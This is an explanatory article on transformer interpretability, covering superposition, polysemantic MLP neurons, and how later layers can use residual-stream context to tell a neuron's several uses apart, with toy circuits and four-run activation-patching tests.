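# How a neuron in a language model can serve several functions that the residual stream tells apart

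## What are MLP neurons, the residual stream and superposition?

Transformers, the neural networks that underlie current language models, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Their layers contain neurons, units that each produce a single number, which is large when some pattern is present in the input and near zero otherwise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, would like to label each neuron with the one thing it detects. They mostly can't, because many neurons in language models produce a large number for several inputs that seem unrelated. How much this hinders the model depends on what else the later layers receive along with the neuron's output.

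### What one neuron reads and writes

A transformer keeps a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer then computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on one position at a time.

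Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer, an MLP layer changes the stream $x$ to

$$x' = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices, $b$ is a learned vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A simple choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

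Neuron number $i$ consists of one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, call it $r_i$, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, call it $w_i$. It computes $a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x + b_i)$, which measures how far the stream $x$ points along $r_i$, and adds $a_i w_i$ to the stream. The neuron is therefore said to read one direction and write one direction. In what it writes, only the size of $a_i$ depends on the input. If two unrelated inputs both drive the neuron to an activation of 3, it adds the same vector, $3w_i$, for each, so that vector can't be used to tell the inputs apart.

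Llama, OLMo and many other recent models use a gated version, in which each neuron reads two directions, $g_i$ and $r_i$, but still writes only one (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The neuron multiplies the results of the two reads to get its activation, $a_i = \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(r_i \cdot x)$, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU.

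What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later component adds its negative. Some neurons do remove directions in this way. Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and writing directions of neurons in 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to reinforce a direction they read, while those in later layers lean more towards removing it. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream.

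The sum is exact, but changing one term can also change the later ones. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector $v$ at one layer does not simply shift the final state by $v$, because every later MLP, attention layer and normalisation step responds nonlinearly to the changed input. Knowing that a piece of information is in the stream is therefore not enough to tell what later layers do with it.

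### Why neurons have a privileged basis and the stream does not

The residual stream and the layer of neurons are both lists of numbers, but the architecture gives special status only to the individual entries of the neuron layer. Suppose we rotate the stream by any rotation matrix $R$, replacing $x$ with $Rx$. We also replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$, and adjust everything else that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way. Since $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, every neuron fires as before and the predictions are unchanged. The architecture therefore gives us no more reason to expect coordinate 212 of the stream to be meaningful than a direction picked at random. This is what researchers mean when they say that the stream has no privileged basis.

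Unlike the residual stream, the neurons cannot be rotated without changing what the layer computes, because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If two ReLU neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, they output $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating the result back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. So a change of basis in a layer of five neurons does not yield five new neurons, as Neel Nanda puts it in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. This is why it makes sense to ask what a neuron means, but not what a coordinate of the residual stream means.

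In trained models, the stream's axes are not entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 1,280 stream dimensions and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. But when they rotated the stream of a trained variant whose normalisation treats all directions alike, the loss (the measure of prediction error) barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built in did as well as ordinary ones. They provisionally attribute the stream's alignment with its axes to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The alignment seems to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

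### Features and superposition

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or the current word being a surname. There is no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts a mixture of cat and car as readily as cat. The second, any property people can understand, excludes properties that people have yet to discover. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition makes the substantial assumption that a neuron has two uses only because the network is too small to give each use its own neuron.

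Most work also assumes that features correspond to directions. The activation vector is then the sum of $s_j d_j$ over all features, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $s_j$ is the strength with which it is present. A later neuron can detect feature $j$ by taking the dot product of the activation vector with $d_j$.

A neuron is monosemantic if it fires for one feature and polysemantic if it fires for several seemingly unrelated ones. The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage, Hume and their co-authors, is the standard source for the idea, though it credits earlier work. It gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition.

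Their best-known example squeezes five features into two numbers and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $f$ holds the strengths of the five features, and each column of $W$ is the direction in the plane that the network learns for one feature. In the artificial data, every feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features count for more. When the features are dense ($S$ near zero), the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At $S$ = 80% it keeps four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

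The opposite pairs show why this can work. Let two features share one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. If only the first is present, at strength 0.7, the stored number is 0.7. The first feature's readout is then 0.7 and the second's is $\text{ReLU}(-0.7) = 0$, and both are correct. The readouts are wrong only when both features are present, because the features then offset each other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also adds $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ to its neighbours' readouts, though a slightly negative $b$ can reduce this error. This unwanted effect of one feature on the readout of another is called interference. It causes little error as long as features seldom occur together. With five independent features, the chance that two or more are present at once is about 26% at $S$ = 80% and about 8% at 90%.

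Only a nonlinear network can gain from such sharing. Real models also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Lawrence Chan argues in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that polysemanticity and superposition are different things. Polysemanticity, where one neuron serves several features, is something researchers observe. Chan cites an exercise in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them. (A neuron can also fail that test by having no describable pattern at all, so this is not a count of polysemantic neurons.) Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause. If a layer represents more features than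 it has neurons, some neurons must serve several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and Chan gives three ways this can happen.

1. **The features fit, but they do not line up with the neurons.** Chan trained a network of four ReLU neurons to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$. Such a network can use the identity $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$, so its neurons respond to sums and differences. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find a neuron that fires when either is large and may call it polysemantic, although the problem has two dimensions and there are neurons to spare. Training can also simply stop at a messy solution that is good enough. In other small experiments of Chan's, networks wide enough to solve the task perfectly still preferred solutions with polysemantic neurons.

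2. **The features are not directions.** Chan points to an image classifier in which multiplying one layer's activations by a constant, which leaves their direction unchanged, switched the label from cougar to fire screen. If direction alone carried the meaning, that should not happen. He adds that the result may not carry over to modern transformers, which normalise their activations differently.

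3. **There are no features in any useful sense.** A network can in principle memorise its data like a lookup table, with each item stored under a dense binary code. The constructions in the mathematical literature need extremely large or small weights and are probably too contrived for training to find.

Chan doesn't demonstrate any of these in a real language model, and he thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice. So far, the distinction rests more on logic than on experiments. But it does mean that counting polysemantic neurons isn't enough to work out how many features a layer represents.

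### Two different shortages

Superposition can occur both in the residual stream and among the neurons, but the shortage is different in each. The stream is short of dimensions. In an example from Nanda's glossary, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the stream has 768 dimensions, so there almost have to be more features than dimensions. The stream only stores and carries information, so interference arises when a component reads along one direction and also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Nanda calls superposition in the stream "bottleneck superposition".

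Nonlinear units are the scarce resource in an MLP layer, and Nanda uses the term "neuron superposition" for using $n$ of them to compute more than $n$ features. Features that share a neuron pass through $\sigma$ together, so a change in one can alter the neuron's response to another. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can compute this way by training small ones to output the absolute value of each input. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact solution takes two neurons per feature. The networks had 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features exactly, but were given 100. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, neurons served several and the network still produced useful approximations.

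In one pattern in these networks, a shared neuron reads one feature with weight 2 and another with weight $-\frac{1}{2}$, and writes to the two corresponding outputs with weights $\frac{1}{2}$ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right size, but the first also spills into the second's output at four times its strength. A separate neuron pushes the second output down when the spill would do harm, and the final ReLU sets negative values to zero. The shared neuron's output is ambiguous on its own, and the separate neuron's activity compensates for this.

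*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code for coloured shapes in which each neuron takes part in representing several colours or several shapes. Neurons A and B firing together represent green, and D and E firing together represent square, so the combination identifies the colour or shape even though a single neuron does not.

### Penalties and dictionaries

Several techniques force most units to be inactive on any one input. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |h_i|$ to the loss during training, so any activity in the hidden units $h$ increases the loss in proportion to $\lambda$. TopK sets a hard limit by keeping the $K$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces TopK to a 2014 paper by Makhzani and Frey.

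A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations after the fact. It encodes an activation vector into a longer one with few nonzero entries, then rebuilds the original as a sum of the matching directions from a learned dictionary. A transcoder, as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) explains, has the same architecture but a different target: from the input of a component such as an MLP layer, it predicts that component's output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) sets the two training losses side by side. For an MLP layer with input $x$ and output $y$, and with $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the dictionary, they are

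$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - D\,\text{TopK}(Ey)\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{transcoder}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - D\,\text{TopK}(Ex)\rVert^2$$

An SAE of this kind encodes only the layer's output $y$, whereas the transcoder encodes the residual stream that the layer takes as input. If two inputs produce the same $y$, the SAE must encode them identically, but the transcoder can encode them differently.

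The model's later layers also have access to more than $y$. Elhage and colleagues recall that the superposition hypothesis grew out of a simpler guess, that the combined activity of other neurons determines what a polysemantic neuron represents. In a transformer, $x$ could also help determine this, because later layers receive the neuron's output already added to $x$, which holds the token's own encoding and whatever earlier layers wrote that has not since been removed. The question is whether, when a neuron fires for two unrelated things, the rest of the model has enough information to tell which one occurred.

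## How can the residual stream tell apart two uses of one neuron?

If the rest of the residual stream differs between a neuron's two uses, a later component can combine that difference with the neuron's output to respond to only one of them. This is called a joint encoding because identifying the input takes both the neuron's firing and some other content of the stream. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah reported such a neuron from a small trained transformer and described it as in superposition with the residual stream.

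### One neuron for two phrases

Take the stream at the second word of a two-word phrase. It has held the current token from the start, and an attention head in an earlier layer has copied in the previous token. Four features matter here, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not: the previous token is "San" ($p_S$) or "machine" ($p_M$), and the current token is "Francisco" ($c_F$) or "learning" ($c_L$). Each has its own direction, and all the directions are at right angles. An MLP neuron reads all four:

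$$N = \text{ReLU}(p_S + c_F + p_M + c_L - 1)$$

The neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on both "San Francisco" and "machine learning", so it adds the same vector, along a fifth direction, for both phrases.

Any later component that takes a direction of the stream as input is a reader of that direction. It may be a neuron, an attention head or the output layer. Here, two neurons in a later layer each read $N$ together with one token:

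$$R_1 = \text{ReLU}(N + c_F - 1), \qquad R_2 = \text{ReLU}(N + c_L - 1)$$

| Text | $N$ | $c_F$ | $c_L$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| machine learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I am learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| San learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, each reader responds only to its own phrase. In the third, the word "learning" is present but $N$ does not fire, so $R_2$ does not fire either. $R_2$ gets the last row wrong because $N$ fires for any first word on its list followed by any second word on its list, and $R_2$ has no information about which first word it was.

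These mistakes become more common as a neuron takes on more phrases. With $k$ two-word phrases that have no words in common, $N$ fires for $k^2$ pairs of words, of which only $k$ are right, so ten phrases give 90 wrong pairs. Most of these do no harm because nobody writes "San learning". But a neuron for "hot dog" and "police station" would also fire for "police dog", and the reader that combines $N$ with "dog" would respond as if the text said "hot dog". Sharing a neuron therefore causes the fewest errors when the words in its phrases don't recombine into other phrases that people write.

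The circuit also shows that a joint encoding can work but use more neurons than necessary. A neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(p_M + c_L - 1)$ gives the correct output for all four rows without using $N$, so two neurons of that kind can replace the three in the shared design. $N$ becomes useful if reading it takes no extra neurons, as with the output layer, or if the previous token is no longer available when $N$ is read.

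### Why the reader needs a nonlinearity

No weighted sum of $N$ and $c_L$ can do what $R_2$ does. Suppose a reader computes $aN + bc_L + e$. For its output to be zero on unrelated text, "San Francisco", and "I am learning", $e$, $a$, and $b$ must all be zero, respectively. Its output is then also zero on "machine learning". The reader has to respond to the combination of its two inputs, which $R_2$ does by using a ReLU with a threshold.

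A gated neuron can combine them by multiplication. If its gate reads $N$ and its other input reads $c_L$, its activation is $\text{Swish}(N)\,c_L$. Since Swish(1) is about 0.73 and Swish(0) is 0, the activation is 0.73 on "machine learning" and exactly 0 on "San Francisco" and "I am learning", with no threshold needed. If the other input reads $c_L - c_F$ instead, the activation is +0.73 on "machine learning" and −0.73 on "San Francisco". The neuron then adds a vector to the stream for one phrase and the negative of that vector for the other, so one gated neuron is enough to tell the two uses of $N$ apart.

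*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats gated neurons in general as two features each, one for each sign of the activation. When such a neuron fires strongly, it is selective for roughly one direction. This is the sum of its two reading directions if the second read is positive, and their difference (second minus gate) if it is negative. A gated neuron that reads $N$ and "learning" therefore behaves much like $R_2$ when it fires strongly, because $R_2$ also responds to their sum.

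### When the directions overlap

Now suppose the stream holds features in superposition, and the directions for "Francisco" and "learning" overlap with a cosine of 0.2. $N$ reads both directions, so each token contributes 1.2 to its input. Dividing $N$'s weights on these two directions by 1.2 brings its activation back to 1 on either phrase.

$R_2$ is harder to get right. Its reading along the "learning" direction also includes a fifth of "Francisco", so on "San Francisco" it computes 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 where it should give 0. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.2 removes the leak, but the output on "machine learning" falls to 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. Multiplying the reader's weights and threshold by 1.25 restores the output to 1, but also amplifies any other disturbance by a quarter. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned the same remedy, a slightly negative offset with larger weights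 to compensate.

The reader could also change the direction it reads. If it subtracts 0.2 times the "Francisco" direction from the "learning" direction, it gets exactly 0 from "Francisco" and 0.96 from "learning". This loses 4% of the signal, compared with 20% for the higher threshold. It works for a few overlapping directions, but not for thousands of them in a stream with fewer dimensions than features.

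The sign of the overlap also matters. With a cosine of −0.2, $R_2$ computes 1 − 0.2 − 1 on "San Francisco", which the ReLU turns into 0, and its output on "machine learning" is still 1. The negative overlap causes no error in $R_2$'s output because "Francisco" and "learning" are never the current token at the same position. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to overlap, more often with a negative sign than a positive one.

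### When both contexts are present

Only one token can be current at a position, so the two phrases exclude each other, but other kinds of context can occur together. Suppose a neuron fires for case citations in legal text and for molecular formulas in chemistry text. One reader combines the neuron with the feature "legal text", and the other combines it with "chemistry text". In a court ruling on a drug patent, both context features are on, so a single formula sets off both readers. Each reader's input is exactly as large as it would be for its own use of the neuron, so no threshold can tell the two uses apart.

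Features that describe a whole passage are more prone to this confusion than features of a single token, because a passage can have many properties at once. The harm depends on how often the two contexts occur together in the text the model has to predict. If court rulings on drug patents are rare enough, confusing the two uses may harm the model's predictions less than having a neuron free for something else improves them.

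### What normalisation changes

The formulas so far leave out the normalisation step before each read. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it, the usual version is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. (The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.) A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out $\mu$.

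The division by $\sigma$ affects joint encodings most. Both $N$ and the token arrive at the reader divided by a number that varies from position to position. The reader's weights can compensate for the average $\sigma$, but not for the variation. If $\sigma$ at some position is $s$ times its average, then

$$R_2 = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{N + c_L}{s} - 1\right)$$

At $s$ = 0.8 this gives 0.25 on "San Francisco", a leak not caused by overlapping directions. At $s$ = 2 the reader is inactive on "machine learning". A threshold of 1.5 is safer because it keeps the reader inactive on "San Francisco" when $s$ is above 0.67, and active on "machine learning" when $s$ is below 1.33.

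The scale $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream, so, as Baroni and colleagues point out, each component affects almost every later one through it. When they held $\sigma$ fixed to estimate what individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small contribute directly to the output, the estimates were off by 49% of the true effect on average. But GPT-2 models can work without variation in $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues replaced it with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On a filtered text collection, the loss of the four resulting models was only 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best version with normalisation. If GPT-2 relies on joint encodings, a fixed scale seems to be enough for them.

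A reader's threshold, such as the −1 in $R_2$, can come mostly from the stream itself instead of a learned offset. Tuomi (2026) found this in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*. The stream contains a large component that is nearly the same on all ordinary text, and most neurons read it with a small negative weight. In the middle layers, this reading supplied most of the threshold for more than 99.9% of neurons and was typically about 50 times as large as the learned offset. It takes up only around 1% of a neuron's squared reading weight, which leaves the rest for inputs such as $N$ and $c_L$. Tuomi found the same arrangement in the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, TinyLlama and SmolLM2 models he examined, but not in two OPT models. The Qwen, TinyLlama and SmolLM2 models have no learned offsets at these neurons.

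Normalisation makes this kind of threshold steadier. At layer 8 of Phi-2, dividing by $\sigma$ removed 85% of the constant component's variance, leaving a standard deviation of about 12% of its mean. The fixed −1 is therefore a fair approximation on ordinary text, although the signals it is compared with still vary with $\sigma$.

But the threshold is now part of the stream, and it can disappear. When Tuomi removed the constant component at layer 10, the share of neurons with activations above 0.5 rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Without the threshold, $R_2$ would compute $N + c_L$, which is 1 on "San Francisco", 1 on "I am learning" and 2 on "machine learning", so it would respond to either input instead of requiring both. Feeding the model a single repeated token has a similar effect. $\sigma$ grows 8- to 15-fold, the constant component shrinks, and at layer 24 neurons were active 79%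 of the time instead of 9%. Four different tokens in the input are enough to prevent this, so ordinary text doesn't cause it.

The residual stream also grows gradually with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* estimates that its norm increases by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL. Over 20 layers the norm grows by a factor of 2.4, so a vector written at layer 10 and left alone has about 40% of its original size after normalisation at layer 30. $N$ and the token shrink by the same factor. A later component can compensate with larger weights, but these also amplify any interference added by the layers in between.

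### What happens when a later layer erases the token

$R_2$ works only if no component has removed "learning" from the stream before it reads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, call such removal erasure: one component writes a vector, others use it, and a further component reads it and writes its negative. To measure how much of a written vector $b$ remains in the stream $a$, they use the projection ratio

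$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the vector is fully present and 0 if nothing of it remains along its own direction.

In a model with four layers, Janiak and colleagues followed the output of one attention head in the first layer. Its ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what the later heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the later heads remove the output because they read it. The demonstration is clear, but it covers one head in one small model, and that head seems to carry information about position rather than words.

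In the example, completely erasing "learning" leaves $R_2$ with only $N$ as input. $R_2$ then never fires at its threshold of 1, and if the threshold is lowered enough for it to fire, it fires for both phrases. If a tenth of the token remains, $R_2$ can still recover it by weighting that direction ten times as heavily, but interference of 0.1 along the same direction then counts as much as the word itself. The problem is worse if later components write something new along the cleared direction, which the forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* lists as a possible further step. If the "learning" direction came to mean "inside quotation marks", $R_2$ would fire for a quoted "San Francisco".

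Erasure may affect phrases like the one in this example. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. These probes are simple classifiers that take the stream at one position and predict a nearby token. At most positions, they could recover the current token and the one before it well beyond the early layers. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word that spans several tokens, accuracy on both tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

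This complicates the two-phrase circuit. $N$ is most useful when the residual stream has lost information about the previous token but kept it about the current one, because a reader can then no longer detect "machine learning" directly. At the ends of names, information about both tokens seems to disappear. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it might have moved to directions that the probe doesn't read. Readers before the erasure are unaffected, but later readers would have to tell the phrases apart by something other than the token. If another component has written a feature such as "this is a place", that feature would serve $R_1$ just as well as "Francisco" does.

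MLP neurons that erase directions from the residual stream don't always do so. One that Gerstner and Schütze examined usually removes the direction for the word "again", but it strengthened that direction in some contexts where it was only weakly present. Whether a piece of context is still there when a later component reads the residual stream may therefore depend on the rest of the input.

### Ordinary superposition, where several neurons vote

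In ordinary superposition, other neurons in the same layer distinguish a neuron's uses, as the tokens do for $N$. Suppose a network has to recognise eight famous athletes by first and last name, and reject mixtures such as "Peyton Ruth". One hand-built solution numbers the athletes from 000 to 111 in binary. For each of the three digits, it has one neuron for the four athletes with a 0 in that place and another for the four with a 1. Each neuron adds the inputs for the first and last names of its four athletes and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both names belong to its group.

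"Peyton Manning" activates three of the six neurons, one per digit. A mixture of two athletes activates at most two, one for each digit on which the athletes agree. Adding the six outputs and subtracting 2.5 gives 0.5 for a real name and −0.5 or less for a mixture. The same scheme handles 64 athletes with 12 neurons.

Each of the six neurons has four unrelated uses, so it is at least as polysemantic as $N$. But the three that fire together give the athlete's number, so their outputs would still identify the person even if a later layer erased both names from the stream. In the two-phrase circuit, erasing the tokens would leave only the fact that one of two phrases occurred. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a general construction of the voting kind, in which a single MLP layer detects every pair among $m$ features to within a small error. The layer needs far fewer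 neurons than there are pairs, as long as few features are active at once.

A second hand-built network for the athletes uses only two neurons. It gives each first name a different score, such as +1 for "Babe" and +2 for "Peyton", and gives the matching last name the opposite score. One neuron fires if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. A correct pair adds up to zero, so both neurons stay inactive, while a mismatched pair always activates one of them. This works for any number of athletes, as long as no two share a first or last name. However, the two neurons only detect mismatched pairs and can't be used to identify the athlete.

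If the names are still in the stream, however, this design can serve as a joint encoding, and it fixes the mistake in the table. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" have the scores +1 and −1, and "machine" and "learning" have +2 and −2. The reader computes $\text{ReLU}(c_L - D)$, where $D$ is the summed output of the two neurons. On "machine learning", $D$ is 0 and the reader outputs 1. $D$ is 1 on "San learning" and 2 on "I am learning", so the reader outputs 0 for both. On "San Francisco", $c_L$ is 0, so the reader again outputs 0. The drawback is that these neurons are active more often than $N$, because they fire for every stray "San" or "learning", while $N$ fires only for pairs.

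### One broad function that people describe as two

A neuron may also appear to have two uses because the person describing it has divided one use into two. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined neurons that fire for "bank" both when it means a lender and when it means a riverside. Many of these neurons may just detect the word "bank", although a standard measure would count the two senses as unrelated concepts.

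To separate the two explanations, they compared sentences that use the same word in different senses with sentences that use different words in the same sense. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the neurons' activity was more similar when sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In GPT-2, they also selected neurons that respond reliably to a particular word, without using information about its senses. About 67% of these neurons barely distinguished the word's senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly.

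This doesn't explain away most polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score for word detection, 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons originally classified as polysemantic changed category. They consider this a lower bound. Their data contain only words with several senses.

A neuron in a later layer can use a "bank" neuron $B$ the same way it uses $N$. If "river" is a feature from earlier in the sentence, the later neuron can compute $\text{ReLU}(B + \text{river} - 1)$ and so respond only to the river sense of "bank". But $B$ fires on one condition, the word "bank", while $N$ fires on words from two unrelated lists. So the fact that later layers use context to separate two uses of a neuron doesn't show that the neuron had two functions.

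Testing more inputs can help show whether a neuron has one broad function or several. *What are polysemantic neurons?* discusses an image neuron that fires for cats and cars. If it detected sleekness, it should also fire for snakes and ferrets, but in experiments it did not. Similarly, if $N$ detected the end of any familiar phrase, it should also fire for "New York" and "hot dog", but it does not.

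The check can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. A commenter on Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The value along this direction rises when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

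## How would one test whether a neuron's uses are told apart downstream?

To find out what later layers do with a neuron's output, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and the rest of the residual stream separately, and measure how a later component that reads from the stream responds to each combination. Trying more inputs shows more fully when the neuron fires, but it can't show how later layers use its output.

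### Why a list of top-activating texts can't settle it

Researchers usually study a neuron by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly. For the two-phrase neuron $N$, the list would contain "San Francisco" and "machine learning". The list would be the same if $R_1$ and $R_2$ did not exist and every later component responded to both phrases alike, because nothing after the neuron affects when it fires.

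The neuron's own weights don't show whether its uses are told apart downstream either. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weight vectors of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into "channels", directions that each favour a small set of tokens. Removing the channel of a neuron's reading vector that best matched an input moved the activation on that input towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. Different inputs therefore activate the neuron through different parts of its reading vector.

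The writing vector has channels too, but they all enter the stream together whenever the neuron fires, so they can't separate its uses.

### Four runs instead of one

Activation patching is the standard tool for testing this. Researchers run the model on one text, replace the output of one component with its output on another text, and record what changes. To test for joint encoding, they need to make two replacements, both separately and together.

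Suppose we want to know how $R_2$, the reader for "machine learning", uses $N$. We set $N$ to 1 or 0 and the current token to "learning" or "Francisco", which takes four runs. We have to edit the token after $N$ has fired, or hold $N$ at its chosen value, since it would otherwise respond to the edit. $R_2 = \text{ReLU}(N + c_L - 1)$ then gives:

| | "learning" | "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|
| $N = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
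| $N = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

Holding $N$ at 1 and swapping the token changes the output from 1 to 0. Holding the token at "learning" and switching off $N$ does the same. To combine the four runs into one number, we subtract the neuron's effect in one context from its effect in the other:

$$I = [Y(1, L) - Y(0, L)] - [Y(1, F) - Y(0, F)]$$

where $Y$ is the reader's output, and $L$ and $F$ stand for the two tokens. For $R_2$, this contrast is 1 − 0 = 1. For $R_1$ it is 0 − 1 = −1.

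All four runs are necessary. A reader that computes $N + c_L - 1$ without a ReLU gives the same outputs as $R_2$ in three of them. The two differ only with $N$ = 0 and "Francisco", where the plain sum is −1 and $R_2$ is 0. The neuron's effect on the plain sum is 1 in both contexts, so this reader does not tell the uses apart.

Ordinary patching usually leaves out runs that change one component and independently set another that depends on it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its original value, so no run combines a changed A with a freely chosen B. If B depends linearly on A, we can add a suitable interaction between A and B to any explanation of these runs without changing how well it fits them.

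Connections in trained models are not exactly linear, so patching one component at a time provides some evidence, though it is often weak. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 experiments on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both outputs than when they patched one.

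### Choosing the comparison text

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same contrast for any component $M$ and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through $M$:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two texts, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the model's result on $a'$ when the component's output is taken from $a$. INT is provably zero if either the component or its bypass is the same for both texts, or if the later layers simply add the effects of the component and the bypass.

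The comparison text must be one on which $N$ is inactive, such as "Don Francisco". $N$ equals 1 on both "San Francisco" and "machine learning", so swapping its activation between them changes nothing, and INT is zero even if the joint encoding works perfectly.

With that text, switching off $N$ in "machine learning" lowers $R_2$ from 1 to 0, but switching on $N$ in "Don Francisco" leaves $R_2$ at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this pattern as characteristic of an AND gate, where removing either input changes the output but restoring only one does not. An OR gate gives the reverse. A researcher who only inserts activations into other texts would wrongly conclude that $R_2$ does not depend on $N$.

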